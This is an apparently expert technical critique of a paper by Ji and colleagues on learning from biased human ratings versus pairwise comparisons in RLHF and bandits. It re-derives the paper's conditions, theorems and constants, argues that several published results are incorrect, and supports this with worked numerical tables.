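The bias roughly halves the number of ratings needed for the Great Wall question and quadruples it for the limerick, whose replies are worth only 0.2 and 0.3. Because the squared scale and the true scale both run from 0 to 1, a squared scale that is steeper in one part must be flatter in another. A worst-case guarantee reflects only the flat part, so it can make a bias look harmful even when the bias makes most of the decisions that matter easier.

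### The published example does not meet its own condition

Ji and colleagues write that their example with the squared scale satisfies all three conditions. It does satisfy the first half of Condition 3, because √y₁ − √y₂ is never more than √(y₁ − y₂). The second half would require

r₁² − r₂² ≤ C₂ · (r₁ − r₂)².

The left side equals (r₁ − r₂)(r₁ + r₂), so C₂ would have to be at least (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂). This bound is 11 for rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and 101 for rewards of 0.51 and 0.5. It grows without limit as the two rewards get closer, so no constant works for every pair.

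The proof of Theorem 2 uses the second half. It takes two actions whose true rewards differ by h̄⁻¹(V/√n) and treats the gap between their ratings as at most a constant times V/√n, which is about the size of the noise. The learner would then have a fixed chance of choosing the wrong action. For Corollary 2, Ji and colleagues set the worse reward at 1/2 and the better one at 1/2 + σ/n^(1/4). The scale has slope 1 at 1/2, so the gap between the ratings is much larger than the proof assumes.

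With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the two rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and their average ratings are 0.36 and 0.25. The variance of a rating is 3r⁴σ⁴. With 5,000 ratings per action, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.011. The rated gap of 0.11 is therefore about ten standard deviations, and the chance of an error is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The table shows the same calculation for other values of n.

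| Ratings (n) | Gap in true reward | Gap in average rating | Standard deviation of the rated gap | Rated gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.416 | 0.174 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.0009 | 35 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00009 | 114 |

The corollary needs the last column to stay roughly constant, but it grows like n^(1/4). At 10,000 ratings, the true gap that equals one standard deviation of noise is about 0.009, not 0.1, for actions worth around 0.5.

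Moving the two actions down to the flat part of the scale doesn't repair the proof, because the noise in this example also shrinks there. An action worth 0 always gets a rating of 0. An action worth x gets ratings of x²(1 + ε|ε|), so the signal and the noise both shrink in proportion to x². With 5,000 ratings, the average for the action worth x is about 41 standard deviations above zero, however small x is. More generally, a learner that compares plain averages can separate two actions once their rewards differ by a few percent, and that percentage shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate.

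The slow rate can return because the algorithm replaces negative scores with zero and uses a penalty that depends on the largest possible variance. With two actions, δ = 0.05, a penalty constant of √2 and 10,000 ratings, the penalty is about 0.067. An action worth 0.2 has an average rating of 0.04, which is below the penalty, so its score becomes zero and it ties with an action worth nothing. If the tie goes to the worse action, the learner loses 0.2. The largest reward that can be lost this way shrinks like n^(−1/4), the rate in Corollary 2. The ratings easily distinguish the two actions, but the algorithm discards the difference when it sets both scores to zero. Ji and colleagues do not use this effect in their proof, and a learner that keeps negative scores avoids the tie.

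The upper bounds hold despite these objections, since the proof of Theorem 3 uses only the first half of Condition 3. Corollary 3 is a valid but pessimistic guarantee for the published example. The n^(−1/4) rate does occur when the scale is flat at the bottom and the noise does not shrink there, as in the case with a constant standard deviation of 0.25.

### Condition 3 rules out the slow rate

Switching to a scale that satisfies the whole of Condition 3 would not save Corollary 2, because no such scale can produce a slow rate. If we divide the reward range from 0 to R into k equal steps, the second half of the condition implies that the average rating rises on each step by at most C₂ times its rise on the first. The k rises add up to h̄(R), so the first is at least h̄(R)/(C₂k). The average rating therefore grows at least in proportion to the reward near zero, and h̄⁻¹(V/√n) is at most a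 constant times V/√n.

If a scale has a slope at every point, the two halves of Condition 3 bound that slope on both sides. The first half keeps every slope above the slope at zero divided by C₁, and the second keeps every slope below C₂ times the slope at zero. Such a scale is therefore a straight line up to constant factors. Theorem 2 remains true for these scales, but the loss it describes shrinks at the usual n^(−1/2) rate, with a different constant.

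In other work on bandits, flatness also multiplies the learner's loss by a constant without changing how the loss grows over time. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) describes problems where the learner chooses its own actions and the average reward is a strictly increasing function of an underlying score. For a standard algorithm from 2010, the total loss over T rounds grows like κ√T, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is larger for flatter functions. But κ can be enormous, and for a logistic curve it can grow exponentially with the size of the model's parameters.

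A large constant factor can make error appear to shrink at a slower rate until there is a lot of data. Suppose ratings follow the squared scale with constant noise of 0.25, and no action is worth less than 0.01. The slope is then at least 0.02, so the gap in value that equals one standard deviation of noise is at most 50 times what it would be without distortion, and it eventually shrinks like n^(−1/2). But with 10,000 ratings, this gap is still 0.061 when the worse action is worth 0.01, close to the 0.071 when it is worth zero. The gap is about four times smaller with a million ratings, and each hundredfold increase in data comes close to the full tenfold improvement only beyond 100 million.

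### How flat are real scales?

How much the distortion matters depends on the shape of h̄ where the good actions are, which theory alone cannot determine. Researchers cannot observe true rewards, so they can only compare ratings with some other measure.

One such comparison suggests that the distortion can be mild. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) relates average image ratings to scores derived from pairwise comparisons. Its fits include linear, quadratic and cubic functions, and it finds a curved relationship hard to justify. It also mentions an earlier study of compressed video that found a quadratic relationship with a very small quadratic term. If comparisons are a fair proxy for true quality, h̄ is close to linear for these images. The evidence is weaker if people distort both kinds of feedback in the same way, because the two measures would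 then agree no matter how distorted the scale was.

Ratings by language models, which developers often use in place of human ones, look worse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several models score the same replies ten times each. Preferred replies often got more than 8 out of 10, but two of the models gave even rejected replies an average between 7 and 8. Scores also changed from one run to the next, and many replies tied. A flat scale would produce this crowding near the top and persistent noise, but the narrow gaps do not prove that the scale is flat, because some of the pairs may really have been close in quality.

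The surviving guarantee also doesn't cover scales that are flat near the top. One example is h̄(r) = 1 − (1 − r)², the squared scale turned upside down, which is steep near zero and flat near 1. It satisfies the second half of Condition 3 but fails the first, which Theorem 3 needs. With constant noise of 0.25 and 10,000 ratings, replies worth 1 and 0.93 have average ratings only 0.005 apart, or one standard deviation of the noise. The true gap is 0.07, but h̄⁻¹(0.005) is only about 0.0025, because the inverse is evaluated near zero, where the scale is steep. A bound that holds for every increasing scale has to use the largest true gap that a rating error can hide anywhere on the scale. Here that gap is between the best replies, which a learner most needs to tell apart.

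## The guarantee for comparisons without bias

Ji and colleagues contrast their results for ratings with Theorem 4, a guarantee for comparisons that assumes the plain BTL model and therefore no bias. The theorem adapts a result by Zhu and colleagues, whose method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps.

### From labels to a policy

The learner first fits a reward to every action in every context. It picks the rewards f that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing the sum over all comparisons of

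log(1 / (1 + e^(−(f(winner) − f(loser))))).

This sum depends only on the differences between rewards, so the learner fixes their overall level by requiring the fitted rewards to add up to zero. It also keeps each fitted reward between −R and R.

A learner that acts on this fit alone can fail for much the same reason as one that trusts a lucky rating. Suppose the egg question has a third reply, C, worth 0.3, and the data contain a single comparison of C with A, which is worth 0.9. Under the plain BTL model, C wins that comparison 35% of the time. If it does, the fit places C as far above A as the limits allow, because that makes the win most probable. The learner then chooses C and loses 0.6. No number of further comparisons between A and B would correct this.

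In the second step, the learner therefore builds a set of plausible rewards. A candidate f belongs to the set if its gaps differ from the fitted gaps by at most b′, in root mean square over the recorded comparisons. In the third step, the learner finds the lowest average reward each policy could have under any candidate in the set, and returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Reply C appears in only one of the n comparisons, so lowering its reward by D changes the root mean square by only D/√n. The set therefore includes candidates that rank C last, which makes C's worst case poor. In general, the reward of an action with m comparisons can fall by up to about b′√(n/m) within the set. Because b′ shrinks like 1/√n, this works like a penalty that shrinks like 1/√m, as with ratings.

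No method can improve on the resulting 1/√n rate in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), where d is the number of features that describe an action and Λ measures coverage.

Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody can run the method exactly when the reward model is a neural network. InstructGPT's developers instead penalized the policy for moving away from the original model, and Zhu and colleagues see their own analysis as a rationale for that penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that such a penalty can replace pessimism if it is part of the objective. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for their objective takes each action at most e^η times as often as the reference policy does, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. At η = 1, a reply that the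 reference policy gives 1% of the time can rise to at most 2.7%, however much the data overrate it. The plain fit then needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to reach an error of ε. But this error is measured on the penalized objective, and a weaker penalty gives less protection. At η = 5, the same reply could rise to about 60%.

### The terms of Theorem 4

Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most

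c₀ · C† · R · ( √((SA + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) + √(S²A² log(n/δ) / n) ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the top of the reward range, and c₀ is a constant that Ji and colleagues leave unspecified. SA, the number of contexts times the number of actions, is the number of rewards the learner has to estimate. C† measures coverage, and γ reflects how informative the labels are about the size of a gap.

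The first term bounds the error in the fitted gaps, averaged over the recorded comparisons. The second term accounts for the difference between those comparisons and the distribution that produced them. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage on the recorded comparisons, so their version has no second term.

### Coverage for pairs

An error in the fitted rewards matters if it changes the estimated value of the best policy, and the learner can detect it only if it changes the gaps between actions that people compared. C† relates the two. It is the largest possible value of

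|Σ ρ(s) v(s, π*(s))| / √(Σ d(s, a, a′) (v(s, a) − v(s, a′))²)

over all errors v that add up to zero. The weight ρ(s) is how often context s arises, and d(s, a, a′) is the probability that a comparison sets a against a′ in that context.

In the chatbot example, C† is 0.5 when the comparisons are spread evenly over the three questions. If only one comparison in a hundred concerns the Great Wall, C† rises to 1.7, and the learner needs about 12 times as many comparisons to keep the first term the same.

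As Ji and colleagues define C†, it is finite only if a chain of comparisons links every action in the context, including the bad ones. This is much stricter than their description of bounded C† as a mild condition that essentially asks the data to cover the actions of the best policy. Suppose there is one context with three actions, and people compare the best action only with the second-best. An error that raises both of these by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.2 adds up to zero. It doesn't change the gap between the two compared actions, but it changes the estimated value of the best policy, so C† is infinite.

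Having more than one context causes a second problem. People only compare actions within a context, so their comparisons also can't reveal an error that raises all rewards in one context and lowers all rewards in another by the same amount. If the two contexts are equally common, the error's effects on the policy's average value cancel, but otherwise C† is again infinite. The chatbot example has a finite C† only because its three questions arrive equally often. If one arrived 34% of the time and the others 33% each, Theorem 4 would give no guarantee.

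Neither problem reflects a real obstacle to learning, since shifting every reward in a context by the same amount never changes which action is best. The remedy is to restore a step that the adaptation drops from the method of Zhu and colleagues, who subtract a reference vector before judging a policy. With a suitable choice of this vector, the learner measures each policy by its advantage over a reference action in each context. Coverage then requires only a chain of comparisons between the best action and the reference action, so actions outside the chain can be missing from the data. In the chatbot example, the corrected coefficient is at most 1 for any mix of questions, as long as the comparisons follow the same mix.

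The reference policy also makes the pessimism easier to interpret. Its advantage over itself is zero, so the learner switches to another policy only if that policy is at least as good under every plausible reward.

### A constant that grows exponentially

The other weak point is γ, which Ji and colleagues define as

γ = 1/(2 + e^(R√(SA)) + e^(−R√(SA))).

γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of R√(SA). The proof uses this slope to convert errors in choice probabilities into errors in reward. Where the curve is flatter, the same error in probability can correspond to a larger error in reward. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 100 context-action pairs, R√(SA) is 10 and 1/γ is about 22,000, even though no true reward gap in this problem exceeds 1.

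The factor √(SA) comes from treating all the rewards as one vector. Zhu and colleagues work with general features and bound a gap by the length of the parameter vector. For a table of separate rewards, that length can grow like √(SA) even though each gap depends on only two entries.

A bound on the largest gap avoids this. The learner already keeps fitted rewards between −R and R, so no fitted gap exceeds 2R, and the proof works with the slope at 2R. For R = 1, 1/γ is then about 9.5, however many actions there are. The published lemma by Zhu and colleagues omits a factor of 2 from the exponent that appears in its proof. The omission is harmless here with four or more context-action pairs, because R√(SA) is then at least 2R. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had already used a bound on the largest reward to analyze separate items in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

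The table shows how many comparisons are needed to reduce the first term to 0.1, calculated directly with R = 1, δ = 0.05, and c₀ = C† = 1.

| Context-action pairs | 1/γ as published | Comparisons, γ as published | Comparisons, slope at 2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 170,000 | 82,000 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 5 trillion | 930,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10³² | 9.1 million |

With 100 pairs, the second term of Theorem 4 still takes about 20 million comparisons to reach 0.1, so the full benefit also depends on measuring coverage on the recorded data.

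The loose constant affects the method as well as the bound, because the learner uses γ to set b′. The gaps of any two candidates differ by at most 4 when R = 1. With 100 pairs and the constant in b′ set to 1, b′ stays above 4 until about 3 billion comparisons. Until then, every candidate counts as plausible, and the learner returns the same policy whatever the labels are. With the slope at 2R, the labels can start to affect the policy after about 580 comparisons.

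### Saturation

Even the corrected constant grows exponentially with R. At R = 5, the largest fitted gap is 10 and 1/γ is back to 22,000. A larger R is equivalent to a higher β, so the guarantee gets worse as people become more decisive, which seems to be the opposite of what should happen.

The cause is saturation. When one action is far better than another, nearly every label favors it, and the few exceptions are the only evidence of how large the gap is. At a gap of 5, the better action wins 99.3% of the time, so it loses about seven of 1,000 comparisons. At a gap of 10, there is a 96% chance that it loses none, and the labels then fit a gap of 10 about as well as a gap of 20. The next table compares how hard it is to order two actions with how hard it is to measure the gap between them, using the usual large-sample formula for the standard error.

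| Gap (β = 1) | Better action wins | Comparisons for a correct majority with 95% probability | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | about 43 | 68 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 81 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 3 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 350,000 |

Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimated rewards is infinite if there is no limit on how large the rewards can be. Choosing a policy requires only the order of the options, but that order sometimes depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so relying on those gaps is not always a weakness in a proof.

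Suppose two good replies are worth 10 and 9, and people have compared each of them only with a terrible reply worth 0. The first loses about 1 comparison in 22,000 and the second about 1 in 8,100. Telling which is better with 95% confidence takes roughly 75,000 comparisons of each good reply with the terrible one. If people compared the two good replies directly, 11 comparisons would be enough. An offline learner cannot request those comparisons, so a guarantee that covers every dataset with connected pairs has to allow for saturation.

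### When the learner chooses the pairs

Much of the recent work studies dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one a person prefers, and tries to limit the total reward it loses over T rounds. According to Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, earlier bounds for linear rewards grow like κd√T, where κ is 1/γ at the largest true gap and so grows exponentially with that gap. The same exponential factor limits guarantees for training language models online. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that in practice one reply often clearly dominates another, which implies a large reward range and makes the bound too loose to be useful. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids the exponential factor, which earlier researchers had conjectured might be unavoidable.

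However, that algorithm's guarantee measures loss differently. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, it scores replies by how often they would be preferred to a fixed policy's replies. This score saturates too, because a reply worth 10 and a reply worth 9 both beat a reply worth 0 almost every time, so choosing the 9 instead of the 10 adds almost no loss. The question remained open for loss in true reward.

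Zhang and colleagues answer it for general classes of reward functions. Their learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward, then chooses an opponent that might be good and whose gap to the first action is uncertain. As learning proceeds, both actions tend to be nearly the best. The gap between them is then small, and the logistic curve is close to its steepest slope of 1/4. For linear rewards between −B and B, the total loss is at most on the order of

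d√(BT) + d²B²/γ²,

up to logarithmic factors, where γ is now the slope at 2B. The exponential factor no longer multiplies √T, but it has not disappeared. With B = 5 and a single feature, the second term is about 12 billion. Since a round can cost at most 20 by their measure, which adds up the shortfalls of both actions, the bound is weaker than that trivial limit for the first 600 million rounds. The first term becomes the larger one only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

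Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach a similar result with an algorithm that chooses both actions together, favoring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain gap between them. κ again appears only in a lower-order term of their bound. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct observations of reward. This conclusion applies to how the loss grows over a very long run, and it requires a learner that can choose its own pairs.

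Choosing which pairs to compare does not solve every coverage problem either. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes worst-case proofs in which any learner, online or offline, needs exponentially many samples because the starting policy almost never takes the best action, so comparisons rarely include it. A steeper logistic curve would not help, because the obstacle is missing data rather than saturation.

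### Two bounds for different problems

Ji and colleagues write that Theorem 4 "marks a clear distinction from the negative results for human rating". The main negative result is Theorem 1, in which the LCB algorithm fails on a problem with n ratings and n² actions. A fair comparison would apply Theorem 4 to a problem of the same size.

With one context and n² actions, the first term of the bound in Theorem 4 is at least √n/γ and the second is at least n√n, so both grow with the amount of data. At n = 10,000 and R = 1, the first term is about 950 even with the corrected γ, and the second is about 3.5 million, but no policy can lose more than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that comparisons succeed where ratings fail.

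The comparison method fails too. With n² actions, b′ is so large that every candidate reward is plausible for any sizeable n. Because each candidate's rewards sum to zero, the policy with the best worst case then picks uniformly among all the actions. At n = 10,000, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of choosing the best action. This happens even when C† is just under 1 because every comparison includes the best action.

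A different method can handle that case. Suppose every comparison pairs the best action with a randomly chosen poor one, with a gap of 1. The learner could score each action by the share of its comparisons it wins, minus the penalty for feedback between 0 and 1. At n = 10,000, the best action wins about 73% of its comparisons and scores about 0.70, while a poor action that wins its only comparison scores about −2.3. This works because labels stay within a fixed range. Ratings on a scale with fixed ends allow the same penalty, so the advantage comes from the feedback's fixed range rather than from comparing actions.

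If the number of actions stays fixed while data accumulate, the LCB algorithm also finds the best action. In Theorem 2, though, the loss from ratings shrinks at a rate set by the bias h̄. This bias does not appear in Theorem 4 because the theorem's model of comparisons leaves it out.

Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on more equal terms in 2015, with no bias in either and Gaussian noise in the ratings. They found that the squared error in estimated rewards scales the same way for both with the number of items and answers, differing only by a constant factor. Which kind is better therefore depends on how noisy a single rating is relative to a single comparison, however many answers are collected.

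## Ratings and comparisons under the same bias

In Theorem 5, Ji and colleagues give people who compare the same bias as people who rate, for one simple problem.

### The biased BTL model

The biased BTL model keeps the logistic curve but applies it to biased rewards:

P(a preferred to a′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = h̄(r(a)) − h̄(r(a′)).

In this section, g always means the biased gap. People now compare actions on the same squared scale they would use to rate them. The two limericks, worth 0.3 and 0.2, have biased rewards of 0.09 and 0.04, so the better one wins 51.2% of comparisons instead of 52.5%. Because h̄ preserves the order of the rewards, the better action still wins more than half the time, and enough comparisons will identify it.

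Learning from biased comparisons is also as slow as learning from biased ratings where the scale is flat. Suppose the worse action is worth 0 on the squared scale. With 10,000 comparisons, a true gap of 0.14 between the two actions produces a signal of only one standard deviation of the noise. With a million comparisons, the gap needed to produce a one-standard-deviation signal is still 0.045, so a hundredfold increase in data again shrinks it only about threefold.

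Theorem 5 covers a single context with two actions whose biased rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ratings carry additive noise with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², and each action gets half of the ratings. Ji and colleagues state that, for the same probability of finding the better action,

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ².

They conclude that ratings always need fewer answers than comparisons when σ² is at most 4, and that comparisons have no provable advantage when both are equally biased and uncertain. The problem has no rarely seen actions and no heavy tails, so the failure in Theorem 1 cannot occur, and the two kinds of feedback differ only in how quickly their answers reveal a gap.

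The bias doesn't change the ratio of comparisons to ratings because both methods have to detect the same g. On the squared scale, the gap between the limericks halves from 0.1 to 0.05, which quadruples the number of answers each method needs. With σ = 0.25, the total number of ratings rises from 68 to about 270 and the number of comparisons from about 1,080 to 4,330, so there are 16 times as many comparisons as ratings with or without the bias.

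### Deriving the ratio

With N ratings in total, each action's average has variance 2σ²/N, and the difference between the averages has variance 4σ²/N. The learner errs if noise pushes this difference from g to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of that to e^(−g²N/(8σ²)). Setting this equal to the accepted failure probability δ gives

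ratings needed = 8σ² log(1/δ) / g².

For comparisons, the better action wins with probability p, which is close to 1/2 + g/4 when g is small. The majority is wrong only if the share of wins falls at least p − 1/2 below its expected value. For labels that are either 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²), or about e^(−g²N/8). So

comparisons needed = 8 log(1/δ) / g².

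The ratio is therefore σ², four times the limit in Theorem 5. It falls slightly as the gap grows, because the logistic curve flattens, but it is still 0.85σ² at g = 1, the largest gap the theorem allows. Ratings need fewer answers than comparisons when σ is below about 1, rather than below 2 as the limit in Theorem 5 implies.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of answers, which may be more than necessary. The next table therefore uses the normal approximation to find how many answers give a 95% chance of success at g = 0.2.

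| σ | Ratings needed | Comparisons needed | Ratio | Limit claimed in Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 270 | 270 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1,080 | 270 | 4 | 1 |

Theorem 5 is false as stated. It implies that ratings need fewer answers than comparisons at σ = 2, but ratings need four times as many.

### Where the published constant goes wrong

The published proof gives σ² log(1/δ)/g² ratings, an eighth of the correct figure. A factor of four comes from misapplying Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper's appendix states correctly. The remaining factor of two comes from solving for the number of ratings of one action and reporting it as the total for both.

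For comparisons, Ji and colleagues use a different inequality, the multiplicative Chernoff bound. They describe it as tight in most cases, but when p is close to 1/2 it requires twice as many comparisons as Hoeffding's inequality. Their count is therefore about 16 log(1/δ)/g², which is sufficient but more than necessary.

The ratio of the two published counts approaches σ²/16 for small gaps. Ji and colleagues give the limit as 0.25σ², and this last error happens to bring the theorem closer to the correct answer.

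With g = 0.2, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formulas give 75 ratings and about 1,330 comparisons. A learner with 75 ratings would choose the wrong action 19% of the time, above the 5% target, while 270 comparisons would be more than enough to meet that target.

Even with the correction, comparisons are less useful than ratings in this model. A rating between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which happens when people give 0 and 1 equally often. Even at this maximum, the standard deviation is well below the corrected threshold of 1, so 68 ratings are as useful as 270 comparisons.

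### The unit of noise

That result looks odd, because the noisiest possible rating on this scale is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose one reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of people and the other gets one from 40%. An annotator could compare the replies by randomly giving each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at these rates, independently, then choosing the one with the better rating and tossing a coin if they tie. This crude procedure picks the better reply 60% of the time. Under the biased BTL model, with the same gap of 0.2, people pick it only 55% of the time.

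The model makes people this indecisive because it fixes the inverse temperature β at 1 while keeping biased rewards between 0 and 1. With a general β, the better action wins with probability close to 1/2 + βg/4, and the number of comparisons needed falls to 8 log(1/δ)/(β²g²). The ratio of ratings to comparisons becomes

β²σ².

This is also roughly the number of ratings that one comparison replaces. For example, 11 comparisons replace the 68 ratings with σ = 0.5 when g = 0.2 and β = 5.

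| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| β = 5 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| β = 10 | 1 | 6.3 | 25 |

Theorem 5 gives a threshold for σ alone, which depends on the units of reward, unlike the product βσ. The threshold is meaningful only because the theorem implicitly sets β = 1. The proof doesn't justify this choice, even though the value of β determines which method performs better.

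Real ratings give some idea of how large β must be for comparisons to need fewer answers than ratings. Janowski and Pinson studied video viewers whose rating errors had standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.30 of the scale's width. If the ends of the scale stand for rewards of 0 and 1, β must exceed a value between 3.4 and 9.3. At those values, if two clips' rewards differed by 0.2, people would pick the better one 66% to 87% of the time.

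Researchers can measure β instead of assuming it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. They propose asking people questions for which the reward is already known and fitting β to the answers, separately for each kind of feedback. In their simulated navigation tasks, fitting β gave much better results than setting it to 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then gave too much weight to mistakes in the feedback.

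When two replies have a known gap of 0.2, β is easy to estimate from how often the better one wins. If it wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the estimate is 5, with a margin of error of about 0.7. If it wins 550, the estimate is 1. Either result would help more in choosing between ratings and comparisons than Theorem 5 does.

### What would equal noise mean?

Ji and colleagues describe the two kinds of feedback in their setting as equally uncertain, but σ = 1 and β = 1 are not obviously the same amount of uncertainty. A more natural definition of equal uncertainty assumes that people compare two replies by silently rating both and reporting which rating is higher. If each silent rating has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2·σ. For small gaps between the replies, this is equivalent to a β of about 1.13/σ.

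One comparison then replaces about 1.27 ratings. At g = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, 53 comparisons are enough, against 68 ratings. By this definition, the learner needs slightly fewer answers with comparisons, but each comparison takes two silent ratings, so 53 comparisons take 106 judgments, compared with 68 for the ratings. Recording both silent ratings would give the learner more information than recording only which was higher.

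The result also depends on the number of replies. With only two, every comparison measures the one reward gap that matters, but with many, each comparison measures a reply against another whose reward is also uncertain. If people compare all pairs equally often and the aim is to estimate every reward, the same calculation shows that one comparison is worth 0.64 ratings when there are many replies. Ratings are already slightly more informative than comparisons when there are three.

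This count ignores the average reward of all the replies, which ratings reveal and comparisons don't. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, warn that counting knowledge of this average as progress would unfairly favor ratings. Learning that all the replies are better than expected reduces the uncertainty about each one but doesn't help to choose between them.

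### The minimax theorem of Shah and colleagues

An earlier theorem does not fix the noise in advance. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) consider two ways to collect n answers about d items. People either rate each item n/d times, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_c, or compare every pair equally often. The comparisons follow the Thurstone model, where a person perceives the gap between two items with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_o and reports its sign. This model behaves much like the BTL model, with a smaller σ_o corresponding to a larger β.

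The theorem concerns the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case error that any method of estimation can achieve. For ratings, the squared error per item is exactly dσ_c²/n. For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n.

The factor κ depends on how large the rewards can be relative to σ_o and is at most 1/4. Both methods therefore depend on d and n in the same way, as in the 2015 result described earlier. Up to constant factors, which method is better depends on the noise in a single answer, as in the corrected version of Theorem 5.

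Shah and colleagues (2015) do not settle how much noisier ratings must be before comparisons are better, because their constants are very loose. Even with κ = 1/4, σ_c must be at least nine times σ_o for the theorem to prove that comparisons are better, and less than about a seventieth of σ_o for it to prove that ratings are better. They leave the exact boundary to future work.

When the gaps are small relative to the noise, a direct calculation narrows this range to a single point. If the overall level of the ratings is ignored, the two methods tie at σ_c = 0.63σ_o for two items and at about 0.89σ_o for many. Silent ratings correspond to σ_c = 0.71σ_o, which is between these values, so comparisons do better with two replies and worse with many.

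A simulation in *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) shows the same scaling. It estimated the scores of 100 items from simulated ratings, comparisons or an equal mix, counting each rating or comparison as one answer. Accuracy rose almost identically for all three as the number of answers grew from 10 to 100,000, with a slight edge for comparisons alone.

The practical advice in the 2014 paper follows from its theorem. Before collecting data, a developer should try both ratings and comparisons on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise in each. Ji and colleagues instead try to infer the noise and bias in comparisons from how well comparisons work in practice.

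### Does practical success show that comparisons are less biased?

Ji and colleagues argue that, under their theory, comparisons have no advantage over ratings when bias and uncertainty are equal, though experience suggests that they do have one. They conclude that preference data are probably "subject to less bias and uncertainty in practice". Less uncertainty would explain an advantage, since it means a higher β. But h̄ no longer appears in the ratio, so an advantage is not evidence about bias unless other explanations have been ruled out.

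Removing the bias from comparisons helps them most where the rating scale is flat and can hurt them where it is steep. Suppose people rate on the squared scale but compare true rewards. For the limericks, the gap is 0.1 in the comparisons and 0.05 in the ratings, so each comparison is worth four times as many ratings as under shared bias. For the Great Wall question, the true gap is 0.2 but the squared scale stretches it to 0.28, so each comparison is worth only about half as many ratings as under shared bias.

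Cost is another possible explanation. Comparisons are better value when β²σ² exceeds the cost of a comparison divided by the cost of a rating. With σ = 0.25, β must exceed 4 if both cost the same, or 2.8 if a comparison costs half as much as a rating. Shah and colleagues found that crowd workers usually finished comparison tasks faster, which would favor comparisons even if the answers were equally biased and noisy. However, Goldberger and Rudi note that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and Fageot and colleagues assume in some simulations that a comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating, which would raise the required β to 6.9 or 11.3.

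The effort of rating or comparing items depends largely on how long they take to read or watch. Fageot and colleagues point out that most of the effort of judging a book or a long video goes into reading or watching it. Comparing a new item with one the annotator already knows may therefore take little more effort than rating it.

#### Coarse rating scales

Many rating forms offer only a few answers, which can put ratings at a disadvantage to comparisons even when people's judgment is the same in both. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, so a thumbs-up, for instance, means that the item beats the reference. If the reference is worth 0 and β = 1, replies worth 10 and 9 both get a thumbs-up almost every time. Because of the saturation problem, telling them apart takes roughly 75,000 ratings of each, but only 11 direct comparisons.

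The biased BTL model cannot represent this advantage. It assumes that people compare average ratings, which for these two replies are 0.99995 and 0.99988. Under the model, separating them would take about 1.8 billion comparisons. This makes sense only if people see the two replies as nearly equal. If the form just doesn't allow a higher score, the distortion disappears when people compare the replies directly. The single function h̄ does not distinguish between what people perceive and what the form lets them report.

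*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies noiseless ratings to isolate the effect of coarse scales. When the scale has only a few levels, ranking items finely takes more ratings than comparisons. The paper offers this as one explanation, independent of bias and noise, for the common belief that comparisons are better for ranking.

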